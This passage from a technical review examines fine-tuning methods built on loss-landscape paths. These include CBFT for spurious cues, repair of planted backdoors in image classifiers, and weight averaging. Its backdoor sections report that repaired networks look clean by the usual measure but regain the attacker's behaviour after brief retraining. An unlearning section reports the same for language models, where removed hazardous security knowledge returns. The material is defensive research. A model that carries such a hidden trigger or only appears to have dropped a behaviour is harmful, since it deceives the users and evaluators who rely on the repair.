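| CIFAR-10 | Full CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | No barrier loss | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | No invariance loss | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full CBFT | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | No barrier loss | 44.7 | 99.8 | 17.5 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | No invariance loss | 43.2 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 12.5 |
| Dominoes | Full CBFT | 72.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 9.9 |
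| Dominoes | No barrier loss | 77.1 | 94.9 | 63.2 | 32.7 |
| Dominoes | No invariance loss | 74.2 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 6.93 |

On CIFAR-10, the invariance loss alone removes most of the network's reliance on the cue. Accuracy with a random cue is 69.3 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium rate. Adding the barrier loss raises this by only 4 points. The barrier loss makes more difference when the picture is random, where it reduces accuracy from 24.4 per cent to about chance. Lubana and colleagues therefore overstate the CIFAR-10 result when they conclude that a network trained without the barrier loss cannot stop relying on the cue.

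On CIFAR-100, the barrier loss seems to matter more than the invariance loss. Without the barrier loss, the network predicts the cue's class for 81.6 per cent of random images. Adding the invariance loss to the barrier loss makes no visible difference when 60 per cent of images have the cue, but it does help at some higher shares. At 70 per cent, accuracy with a random cue is 34.7 per cent for full CBFT and 26 per cent without the invariance loss. The invariance loss may be weak here because the 2,500 clean images include only about 25 per class, compared with about 250 for CIFAR-10, so each class average is noisy.

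On the Dominoes dataset, a network trained without the invariance loss uses the cue in reverse. Its accuracy is 74.2 per cent on pictures without clothing but only 40.4 per cent when the clothing matches the class. When 80 per cent of the original images had the cue, the figures were 71.3 and 20.1 per cent. Lubana and colleagues explain that the network can satisfy the barrier loss by becoming anti-correlated with the cue, and that the invariance loss prevents this. But accuracy is almost as low with random clothing as with matching clothing, so the mere presence of clothing may also disrupt the network.

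### Comparison with other ways of fine-tuning

In their main comparison, Lubana and colleagues tested CBFT against three other methods. They trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, a fixed share of which had the cue, and kept another 2,500 images clean.

- Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, starting at a medium learning rate of 0.01 or a small one of 0.001.
- Last-layer retraining, proposed by Polina Kirichenko's group, freezes the network, replaces the output layer with a random one and trains only that layer.
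- Linear probing followed by fine-tuning, proposed by Ananya Kumar's group, retrains the output layer in the same way and then fine-tunes the whole network.

CBFT ran for 20 epochs, as did the final stage of linear probing with fine-tuning, while last-layer retraining ran for 100. The accuracies are averages over three seeds, and the cue was again present in 60 per cent of the original training images.

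| Dataset | Method | Without cue | With cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, small rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last-layer retraining | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
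| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, medium rate | 44.4 | 99.2 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, small rate | 43.1 | 99.6 | 10.3 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last-layer retraining | 35.5 | 99.2 | 12.1 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 35.1 | 93.2 | 10.3 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBFT | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |

All the methods look acceptable on clean images, but they differ when the cue returns. On CIFAR-10, randomising the cue lowers accuracy from 98.4 to 23.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. After CBFT, accuracy with a randomised cue is 73.4 per cent, almost the same as without any cue. When a random picture is shown with a correct cue, the network predicts the cue's class 83.4 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.75 per cent after CBFT.

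The random-cue and random-image scores are the best evidence for CBFT. On CIFAR-10, it scores 71.5 per cent with a correct cue and 74.1 per cent without one, but this similarity is less convincing because the target loss seems to hold accuracy with the cue near 70 per cent on every dataset.

CBFT is clearly less successful on CIFAR-100. The network still uses the cue, since a correct one raises its accuracy from 42.7 to 65.0 per cent, although Lubana and colleagues describe CBFT's representations as "completely invariant" to it. The network relies on the cue more when the cue is more common in the original data. When 90 per cent of those images had the cue, accuracy after CBFT was 28.5 per cent without the cue and 72.9 per cent with it. The network also assigned 46 per cent of random images to the cue's class, compared with 57.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate.

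The target loss may be partly responsible. A classifier that gets only 43 per cent of CIFAR-100 pictures right would usually have a loss well above 1 without the cue. Minimising the absolute value in $L_B$ then means lowering the loss on the original data, which the network can easily do by using the cue. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy on clean pictures is about 74 per cent, a loss near 1 is compatible with ignoring the cue. This explanation is untested. Lubana and colleagues used a target of 1 throughout without tuning it. They say CBFT was fairly robust to the exact value, but they give no figures for other values.

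Results for ordinary fine-tuning fit their explanation of the perfectly correlated case. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a random cue rose from 23.6 to 49.6 per cent as the share of cue images in the original data increased from 60 to 90 per cent. A network that has learned less about the pictures probably has to change more to fit the clean data. Accuracy did not improve in this way with a small learning rate. CBFT's advantage over the best ordinary run therefore shrank from about 50 percentage points at the lowest share to 18.5 at the highest.

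At the 60 per cent share, CBFT scored 72.0 per cent on clean Dominoes images, compared with 77.4 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at less than 2 points. At the 90 per cent share, CBFT was slightly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on clean CIFAR images.

The three baselines used only the 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning, while CBFT also used the 47,500 original images and could compare activations with and without the cue. CBFT without the barrier loss is a fairer baseline because it has both sets of data. Adding the barrier loss to that version brings a modest benefit on CIFAR-10 and a large one on CIFAR-100.

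The baselines might also have done better if the clean images had contained a random cue instead of no cue. A network that followed the random cue would often have been wrong, so the gradient would have reduced the cue's influence. The comparison therefore does not show that last-layer retraining fails whenever a network has learned a spurious cue.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) offers one reason why retraining only the last layer may not be enough. It separates two effects of a shortcut: the network represents the spurious feature, and it loses information about the intended one. Earlier blocks of layers typically contribute more to the first effect and later blocks to the second. Retraining the last layer can change how much weight the network gives each feature, but it cannot remove the spurious feature from earlier layers or restore lost information.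 The study also found that the location of the spurious feature depends strongly on the dataset and architecture, so retraining the same layers may work in one case and fail in another.

### What CBFT requires, and where it is untested

CBFT needs the original weights, the original training data and a set of labelled examples without the cue. The user does not have to mark the cue in each image or describe it mathematically, but collecting examples without a cue usually means knowing what it is. If these examples differ from the original data in some other way, such as the lighting, the invariance loss will penalise the network's response to that difference too.

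Lubana and colleagues say that CBFT aims to make a network invariant to one more feature without changing its other invariances. Their tests measure reliance on the planted cue and on the picture as a whole. They do not show whether, for example, a network that was invariant to lighting stayed so afterwards, or whether the network would rely on the cue again if it were fine-tuned again on data containing it.

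All the reported CBFT results use ResNet-18 and planted cues simpler than the pictures. Natural cues may be harder to separate from the intended feature. Lubana and colleagues propose using image generators to create realistic counterfactual images and extend the experiments to natural settings. The narrow range of tests is understandable, because they present CBFT mainly as further support for their analysis of the loss landscape.

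They also infer from this analysis that ordinary fine-tuning can work well only when the intended feature is about as complex as the cue, because otherwise the network has to cross a loss barrier to switch from one to the other. But similar complexity is not enough. In the linear model, shape and cue are equally simple and no barrier separates the solutions, yet fine-tuning on clean data leaves the cue's weight unchanged. Removing that weight still requires data that contain the cue, or a penalty on the cue's effect.

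### How an alignment survey presents the method

CBFT became known in AI alignment partly through *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. The survey discusses CBFT among methods for training systems that keep working as intended when the data change. It presents CBFT as a promising way to correct out-of-distribution misgeneralisation, in which a system applies an unintended rule in new situations. This describes the method's purpose reasonably well, but the evidence comes from small image classifiers with planted cues, not from language models or systems that pursue goals.

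CBFT computes gradients for the whole weight vector, and nothing in its loss limits how many weights change. The survey is therefore wrong to say that CBFT changes a network's predictions by "changing few parameters". Of the methods in the comparison, only last-layer retraining does that. CBFT does use a small clean dataset, which may be the source of the mistake.

The survey also wrongly says that CBFT maximises the barrier loss $L_B$, an error that would matter to someone implementing the method. CBFT minimises $L_B$, which moves the loss of the mixed networks towards 1. Maximising $L_B$ would push that loss away from 1, and it could grow without limit. The survey also says that research has demonstrated that a missing linear connection implies mechanistic dissimilarity, which Lubana and colleagues only conjecture for practical networks.

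The same part of the survey covers methods that would make useful comparisons for CBFT because they train on data from several sources, or environments. One is risk extrapolation, which minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(\theta), \dots, r_n(\theta)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{n} r_e(\theta),$$

where $r_e$ is the average loss in environment *e* and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty on differences between environments. In the linear model, one environment could be images with a correct cue and the other images without it. The two losses are equal only when the cue's weight is 0, so a strong enough penalty pushes that weight towards 0 without any reference to the original solution. Lubana and colleagues did not include this method among their baselines. Testing it on the same 47,500 original and 2,500 clean images would show whether CBFT gains anything from using the loss landscape.

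### Later methods for spurious cues

Independent tests of CBFT are hard to find, and recent methods for the same problem use different approaches. Path-aware minimisation, a later method for removing planted backdoors, also uses a line back to the original network.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a vision transformer to base its predictions on the intended concept in an image. It uses a mask that marks the concept and a relevance map that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. One part of the loss suppresses relevance outside the mask. Networks trained on the relevance maps alone produced explanations that closely matched the masks, but their accuracy fell severely. The method therefore adds a loss that keeps the predicted class the same as the original network's.

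This approach requires knowing the wanted feature rather than the unwanted cue, so it can reduce reliance on several background cues at once, including ones that nobody has identified. However, a mask cannot separate an object's shape from a misleading texture on its surface, because both occupy the same pixels. The extra loss that preserves the original predictions also favours the wrong answer wherever a cue misled the original network.

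*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses language models and does not require the user to name the cue. It deals with an unwanted factor *S*, such as a persona, that is present in the fine-tuning examples alongside the intended task *T*. It splits the fine-tuning loss approximately into two parts:

$$L_{\text{FT}} \approx \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(T)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(S \mid T)\big].$$

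The second part is large when the model initially assigns a low probability to the factor appearing with the task. For example, if every exercise in a coding dataset is written in the voice of a pirate, the voice is improbable under the model at first and produces a strong gradient. The method also assumes that the factor is coherent across examples, so that the model can express it by recognising one signal in the input and pushing the output in one direction. Together, these assumptions describe a pattern that an algorithm could look for without labels.

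The method can't be expected to find a cue that the model already associates with the task, because the cue is no longer surprising and the second part of the loss is therefore small. CBFT was designed for that case, where a network learned the cue before fine-tuning began.

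## Can paths between solutions help to remove a planted backdoor?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a photograph. When the trigger is present, the network outputs the class the attacker chose, whatever the picture shows. It classifies other images normally, so anyone who downloads a tampered public model will see nothing unusual in its accuracy on them.

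Backdoors are useful for testing whether training has removed a learned feature, because the trigger has no legitimate use in classification and the experimenter can add it to any image. A natural cue such as water, by contrast, is partly informative about boats and hard to edit out of a photograph. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's class. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports rates of 96 to 100 per cent in backdoored image classifiers and below 1 per cent in a classifier trained without the trigger.

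### A path trained on clean images

Lubana and colleagues found that a quadratic path keeps accuracy high only on the kind of data used to train it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already used this limitation in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*. They used a quadratic path to join two networks trained on the same tampered data, and trained the path on 50 to 2,500 clean images. This training keeps ordinary accuracy high along the path but does nothing to preserve the response to the trigger.

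Clean accuracy is usually worst near the middle of such a path, so they mostly took the repaired network from near one end. At *t* = 0.1, the weights are 81 per cent from the first network, 18 per cent from the trained middle point and 1 per cent from the second network. The table compares these networks with ones fine-tuned on the same clean images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

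| Data and network | Clean images | Path: clean accuracy | Path: attack success | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2,500 | 87% | 0.6% | 85% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77% | 2.3% | 83% | 20% |
| SVHN, VGG | 2,500 | 95% | 2% | 93% | 11% |
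| SVHN, VGG | 250 | 87% | 9% | 89% | 30% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |

The path's main advantage is in removing the backdoor when clean images are scarce. With 250 images, fine-tuning gave higher clean accuracy in two of the four cases, although Zhao and colleagues claim that the path's is consistently higher.

Away from the ends of the path, the error on triggered images followed roughly the same curve as the error on clean ones, so the low attack success rate was not due to the network giving triggered images some other wrong class. Moving the weights was not enough on its own to remove the backdoor. Adding random noise to the two tampered VGG networks cut clean accuracy to between 21 and 24 per cent but left attack success above 90 per cent.

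Choosing *t* is difficult in practice. The reported networks are taken at *t* = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7, depending on the data and architecture. A user who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success, and choosing the point with the best clean accuracy would favour the ends of the path, where the backdoor still works.

Most users also have only one tampered network. Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy of it on clean data and connecting the original to the copy. In their example, the copy no longer responded to the trigger. The network at *t* = 0.25 on a path trained with 250 images did not respond either, but it was less accurate than the copy on clean images, so the path gained nothing over fine-tuning in this case.

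### Why a path can keep the backdoor

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, tested this repair method against a wider range of triggers, using 5 per cent of the training data as clean images. On CIFAR-10, with 5 per cent of the training images tampered, it reduced attack success to 7.6 per cent for a simple patch. Attack success was still 99 per cent for a pattern blended into the whole image and 92 per cent for a barely visible trigger that varies from image to image. The method brought attack success below 15 per cent, the paper's threshold for a successful repair, in only one of 16 CIFAR-10 settings. The paper describes the method as connecting a tampered network to a slightly fine-tuned copy, so these results are weaker evidence about paths between two separately trained networks.

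Their explanation is that the copy stays in the same basin as the original, for both clean and triggered images. The backdoor can then persist along a whole path between them, because the loss on clean images doesn't push the path out of that basin.

They therefore use permutation in the opposite way from Git Re-Basin, reordering the hidden units of a copy so that its activations match the original's as poorly as possible. The copy still computes the same function, including the backdoor, but a barrier now separates it from the original, as in the |*x*| example. A path between the two has to rebuild the function along the way, and it is trained only on clean images. The network at *t* = 0.4 on this path has a high loss on triggered images but has also lost some clean accuracy. To recover that accuracy, they realign this network's units with the original's, train another path between the two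 and take the point at *t* = 0.4 again. They repeat the whole procedure three times, with a little fine-tuning between rounds.

This reduced attack success to 10.5 per cent for the blended pattern and 2.2 per cent for the barely visible trigger. Clean accuracy fell by about 4 points in both cases. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes, it typically fell by 4 to 9 points. Peng and colleagues also prove that poor alignment raises an upper limit on the loss along the path. But the actual loss on triggered images could still be low, so the evidence that the method works is experimental.

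### Does the behaviour return after retraining?

Attack success measures a network's behaviour immediately after repair. To test whether the backdoor was gone or only suppressed, Min and colleagues retrained each repaired network for five epochs on a small set of images, all clean except for a handful with the trigger, and measured attack success again. They used so few triggered images that a network without a backdoor would hardly learn the behaviour from them. A rapid rise in attack success is therefore evidence that the repaired network had kept something from its earlier training.

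They tested five removal methods and a control that is impossible in practice, which fine-tunes the tampered network on correctly labelled images containing the true trigger. The table gives averages over four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with 5 per cent of the training images tampered.

| Network | Clean accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair | Attack success after retraining |
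|---|---|---|---|
| Never tampered | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Pruning of suspect units (ANP) | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Feature-shift tuning (FST) | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Fine-tuning with an estimated trigger (BTI) | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the true trigger | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

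All the repaired networks look safe by the usual measure, but after brief retraining, the five practical methods give nearly the same results as no repair. Min and colleagues put the average recovery at about 82 per cent for ANP and 85 per cent for FST, the leading methods at the time. There were exceptions, such as the blended pattern when 1 per cent of the training images had been tampered with, where attack success stayed at 0.8 per cent after pruning and retraining.

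Fine-tuning with the true trigger gave a lasting repair. As with a randomised cue, the labels contradict the unwanted feature directly.

Resistance to retraining still does not prove that the feature is gone. A network that has learned to answer correctly when the trigger is present may have developed an opposing response, which retraining must undo before the backdoor can return. For the blended pattern, the network repaired with the true trigger reached 4.9 per cent after retraining, compared with 8.1 per cent for the network that had never been tampered with. This fits an opposing response, but the other three triggers show no consistent difference of this kind.

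### How far had the repaired networks moved?

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues measured attack success along the straight line from each tampered network (*t* = 0) to its repaired version (*t* = 1). In the control, which was repaired with the true trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until *t* fell below about 0.2, where the tampered network's weights made up more than 80 per cent of the mix. With the other methods, attack success had typically risen above 20 per cent at points in the half of the line nearer the tampered network where the control's was still 2 per cent or less.

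They argue that the practical methods stop too early. Fine-tuning reaches a point where the backdoor no longer works, the loss is low, and the gradient is too small to move the weights much farther. Brief retraining can then bring them back. But the position *t* is a fraction of each line's own length, so these curves do not show how far the networks had moved in absolute terms.

The paper's description of tampered and repaired networks as lying in separate basins is true only in a loose sense. The error it plots is the share of triggered images that the network does not assign to the attacker's class, which should be high for a repaired network. Along the straight line from a tampered network to a repaired one, this error rises from a low point to a plateau and does not fall again. On clean images there was almost no barrier along the same lines, so anyone without the trigger would have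 found the two networks linearly connected.

The network repaired with the true trigger was linearly connected to those repaired by the other methods, and the backdoor stayed inactive all along the lines between them. Yet only one of the two networks joined by each line resisted retraining, so networks in the same connected region can differ greatly in how easily a removed behaviour returns.

### Path-aware minimisation

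If the repaired networks stop too close to the tampered one, a trainer could try to push them farther away. Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimisation (PAM), which does this by computing each gradient at a point nearer the tampered network. Let $W_0$ be the tampered weights, $W$ the current weights, $\rho$ a fixed distance and $\eta$ the learning rate. Each step has four parts.

1. Draw a batch of clean images and images with an estimated trigger, all with correct labels.
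2. Move a distance $\rho$ from $W$ towards the tampered weights: $\tilde W = W + \rho\,(W_0 - W)/\lVert W_0 - W\rVert$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\tilde W$.
4. Return to $W$ and apply that gradient there: $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde W)$.

Training starts at the tampered weights, where the direction in the second part is undefined, so the first step needs separate treatment. Each later step needs about as much compute and memory as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, plus memory for a copy of the tampered weights.

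A model with one adjustable weight shows why this helps. Suppose the shape of the object adds 2 to the score of the right class and the trigger subtracts *w*, so the backdoor works when *w* is greater than 2. The tampered model has *w* = 5. Ordinary fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels lowers *w*, but by the time *w* reaches 0, the loss $\log(1 + e^{-(2-w)})$ is 0.13 and its slope is only 0.12. When *w* is 0, PAM with $\rho = 2$ measures the slope at *w* = 2, where it is 0.5, so it keeps lowering *w*. The loss at the shifted point reaches 0.13 only when *w* itself is −2. Retraining must then raise *w* by more than 4 to restore the backdoor, compared with more than 2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Because *w* is negative, the trigger also counts against the attacker's class.

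Like PAM, CBFT trains through networks on the line back to the original solution. PAM is meant to make those networks answer correctly when the trigger is present, whereas CBFT is meant to make them do badly on data with the cue.

In the setting of the table above, attack success averaged 2.2 per cent after repair with PAM and 4.6 per cent after retraining. With BTI, which supplied the estimated trigger, it reached 92.1 per cent after retraining, so the estimate alone does not explain the improvement. The direction of the shift also matters. Sharpness-aware minimisation also computes its gradient at a shifted point, but it shifts in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When Min and colleagues combined it with BTI's estimated trigger, attack success after retraining averaged 96.5 per cent.

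Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) give a rival account of backdoors in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*. They found that tampered networks lie in sharper minima than clean ones, and they propose removing backdoors by moving the network to a smoother region. Min and colleagues did not include this method in their retraining tests. But sharpness-aware fine-tuning did poorly in those tests, with and without an estimated trigger, which suggests that seeking a flatter minimum is not enough to make a repair last.

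PAM's results vary with the dataset. After retraining, average attack success was 3.7 to 5.0 per cent across the main CIFAR-10 settings, 1.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 7.5 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The paper's text gives an average below 4.5 per cent for all three datasets, which is inconsistent with its tables. The two highest individual rates were about 14 per cent, both for the barely visible trigger. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in most settings, 3 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on Tiny-ImageNet.

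The distance $\rho$ controls this trade-off. For the blended pattern on CIFAR-10, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered post-retraining attack success from 33.3 to 0.3 per cent and clean accuracy from 94.0 to 92.0 per cent. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used $\rho = 0.5$ for two kinds of backdoor and 0.9 for the other two, but a user who does not know the kind of backdoor could not choose $\rho$ this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92 per cent. This requires only clean data, but the main results do not test it with a single setting for all four backdoors.

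PAM also depends on the trigger estimate that BTI reconstructs from the tampered network's behaviour. This estimate is imperfect, as the difference between BTI and the true trigger shows, but it was good enough in these experiments. If it missed the trigger altogether, the images would contain nothing to contradict the backdoor, and PAM would have little basis for removing it.

### Removed knowledge in language models

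Min and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work. Evidence on language models comes from a related problem, unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) studied paths between unlearned models on three benchmarks, which cover facts about fictitious authors, the content of books and news articles, and hazardous knowledge about computer security.

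On the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one, most of the forgetting happened late and quickly. Models along the line stopped reproducing the text word for word before they lost the knowledge in it. The late forgetting resembles what happened on the lines from the tampered image classifiers to the poorly repaired ones, where the backdoor also persisted well away from the tampered end.

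Cheng and Amiri then fine-tuned an unlearned model on ordinary Wikipedia text, and much of the removed security knowledge soon returned. A model made by averaging the weights of several networks along a path between two unlearned models resisted this relearning better. Cheng and Amiri attribute the difference to a smoother loss landscape, but they did not measure how far either model was from the original, so the result does not test the explanation that Min's group gives for backdoors.

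Models along a path can forget to a similar degree but still differ in other ways. On one path between two models that had unlearned news articles, scores for forgotten and retained knowledge barely changed, but a measure of whether an outsider could tell that the articles had been in the training data varied between −100 and +100, the ends of its scale.

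## What does averaging connected solutions do to generalisation?

Weight averaging combines several networks into one by taking the mean of their weights. It has been common in deep learning since 2018, and it often improves accuracy on out-of-distribution data. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than a single network, whereas averaging the predictions of 20 networks requires running all 20. Weight averaging reduces errors that vary from run to run, but it does not remove errors caused by a spurious cue that every run relies on.

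### Why averaging needs a connection

The average of two networks lies halfway along the straight line between them. If that line has no loss barrier, the average's loss is at most the mean of the two networks' losses. The average may be useless if there is a barrier, as in the |*x*| example. With three or more networks, the average can have high loss even if there is no barrier between any pair.

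Networks from unrelated random starts need permutation alignment before averaging. If they are all aligned to one of the networks, the result can depend on which one is chosen. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), instead aligns them all to a shared ordering of the hidden units. This makes the alignments consistent with each other, so mapping units from network A to B to C and back to A returns each one to its original place. Most averaging methods avoid the need for alignment by using networks that share a starting point, usually a pretrained model.

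The lack of a barrier only explains why the averaged network is no worse than the originals. It is often better because it is similar to an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Suppose two networks predict 0.8 and 1.4 when the right answer is 1. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.10. The average prediction is 1.1, which has a squared error of 0.01 because the two mistakes partly cancel.

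To see why averaging weights has a similar effect, let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ be the weights of *M* networks and $\bar\theta$ their mean. Close to $\bar\theta$, the output of each network is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta_m) \approx f(x;\bar\theta) + \nabla f(x;\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_m - \bar\theta).$$

The differences $\theta_m - \bar\theta$ add up to zero, because $\bar\theta$ is the mean. Averaging the equation over all *M* networks therefore removes the last term, leaving

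$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x;\theta_m) = f(x;\bar\theta) + O(\Delta^2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any of the networks and their mean. The left side is the ensemble's prediction, and the first term on the right is the averaged network's prediction. The gap between them shrinks with the square of the distance.

The network *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x* shows how quickly the gap grows. With weights (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), both networks output 0.99 at *x* = 1, and the averaged network, (1, 1), outputs 1, a gap of 0.01. With weights (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which are five times as far from the mean, both networks output 0.75, and the gap is 25 times as large, at 0.25.

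Separate fine-tuning runs may be too far apart for this argument to guarantee much. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) tested the approximation on two to nine image classifiers at a time. Averaging the weights was slightly but consistently more accurate than averaging the predictions. The approximation broke down when the runs used very different learning rates.

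### Averaging along one training run

In 2018, Timur Garipov's group, one of the two that discovered mode connectivity, also used it to build ensembles with little compute. They trained one network for about 80 per cent of the usual time, then varied the learning rate to collect several low-loss networks and averaged their predictions. The same year, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages weights rather than predictions. According to the survey *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024), SWA takes the simple average of checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from different points in a single run.

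Ramé and colleagues compared later versions of this idea on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections, each divided into domains. OfficeHome's domains, for example, are artistic images, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs of household objects. The experimenter trains on all the domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. Every network starts from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet.

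Average accuracy over the five collections was 64.6 per cent for the best of 20 ordinary runs, chosen by validation accuracy. Averaging all the checkpoints of a single run from the 100th training batch onwards raised this to 66.6 per cent. SWAD, a more elaborate method that uses signs of overfitting to decide which checkpoints to include, had a published result of 66.9 per cent.

The SWAD paper attributes the gain to flatness. Averaging finds solutions around which the loss rises slowly, and such solutions should generalise better. Ramé and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explanation is enough. First, the theoretical bound behind it does not control the part of the error caused by the change in data. Second, sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat solutions directly, does worse than averaging on out-of-distribution data. Third, combining the two methods helps on data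 like the training data but not on new domains. The results for BERT fit these doubts, since sharpness was a poor predictor of accuracy on HANS.

### Interpolating between a pretrained and a fine-tuned network

In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman's group proposed WiSE-FT, which interpolates between a network's pretrained and fine-tuned weights. They applied it to CLIP, which can classify images without training on the task by comparing each image with a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a tulip". Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled images improves its accuracy on similar images but can reduce it on others.

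In *MERGETUNE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report results for this kind of interpolation. They fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet and tested it on five related collections: newly collected photographs (V2), drawings (Sketch), photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong (A), paintings and other renditions (R), and objects photographed from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds (ObjectNet). All figures are percentages.

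| Network | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | ObjectNet | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 50.1 | 77.6 | 54.2 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 36.6 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Interpolated | 82.5 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 75.1 | 55.7 | 60.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on four of the five datasets. The interpolated network recovered most of the lost accuracy and outperformed both the original CLIP and the fine-tuned network on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, it remained below the original CLIP. When only the output layer had been fine-tuned, the gain from interpolation was much smaller. Average accuracy across the five datasets rose from 57.4 to 58.6 per cent, about the same as CLIP without fine-tuning.

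Unlike SWA, this method mixes two networks that were trained on quite different data, so it can change which features the final network uses as well as smooth out random differences between runs. The result depends on what the pretrained network had learned.

### Model soups and the choice of runs

Practitioners usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the run with the best validation accuracy and discard the rest. In the same year as WiSE-FT, Wortsman's group suggested averaging the runs' weights to make a "model soup". A uniform soup includes every run. A greedy soup starts with the best run and tries the others in descending order of validation accuracy, keeping each only if the average's validation accuracy does not fall. The greedy soup therefore cannot have lower validation accuracy than the best single run. But the validation images normally come from the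 same source as the training images, so the soup could still be less accurate than that run on images from other sources.

Ramé and colleagues tested uniform and greedy averaging with 20 runs on DomainBed. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 66.8 per cent for uniform averaging and 67.0 for greedy. Greedy averaging was better on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, at 50.5 against 48.9 per cent, because some bad runs pulled the uniform average down. Uniform averaging was better on PACS, which includes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, at 88.8 against 87.9 per cent.

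### How diverse weight averaging divides the error

The method of Ramé and colleagues, diverse weight averaging (DiWA), follows nearly the same procedure as a model soup. What they add is a theory of when averaging helps on new data, and evidence that the runs should differ from each other. For squared error, they divide the expected error of the averaged network into four parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov}\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

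- The bias is the difference between the right answer and the average prediction over all the runs that the training procedure could produce.
- The variance measures how much a single run's prediction differs from that average.
- The covariance measures how far two runs tend to differ from it in the same direction on the same input.
- The last part, which they call locality, depends on the squared distance between the runs' weights and their mean. It is the error from treating the averaged network as an ensemble.

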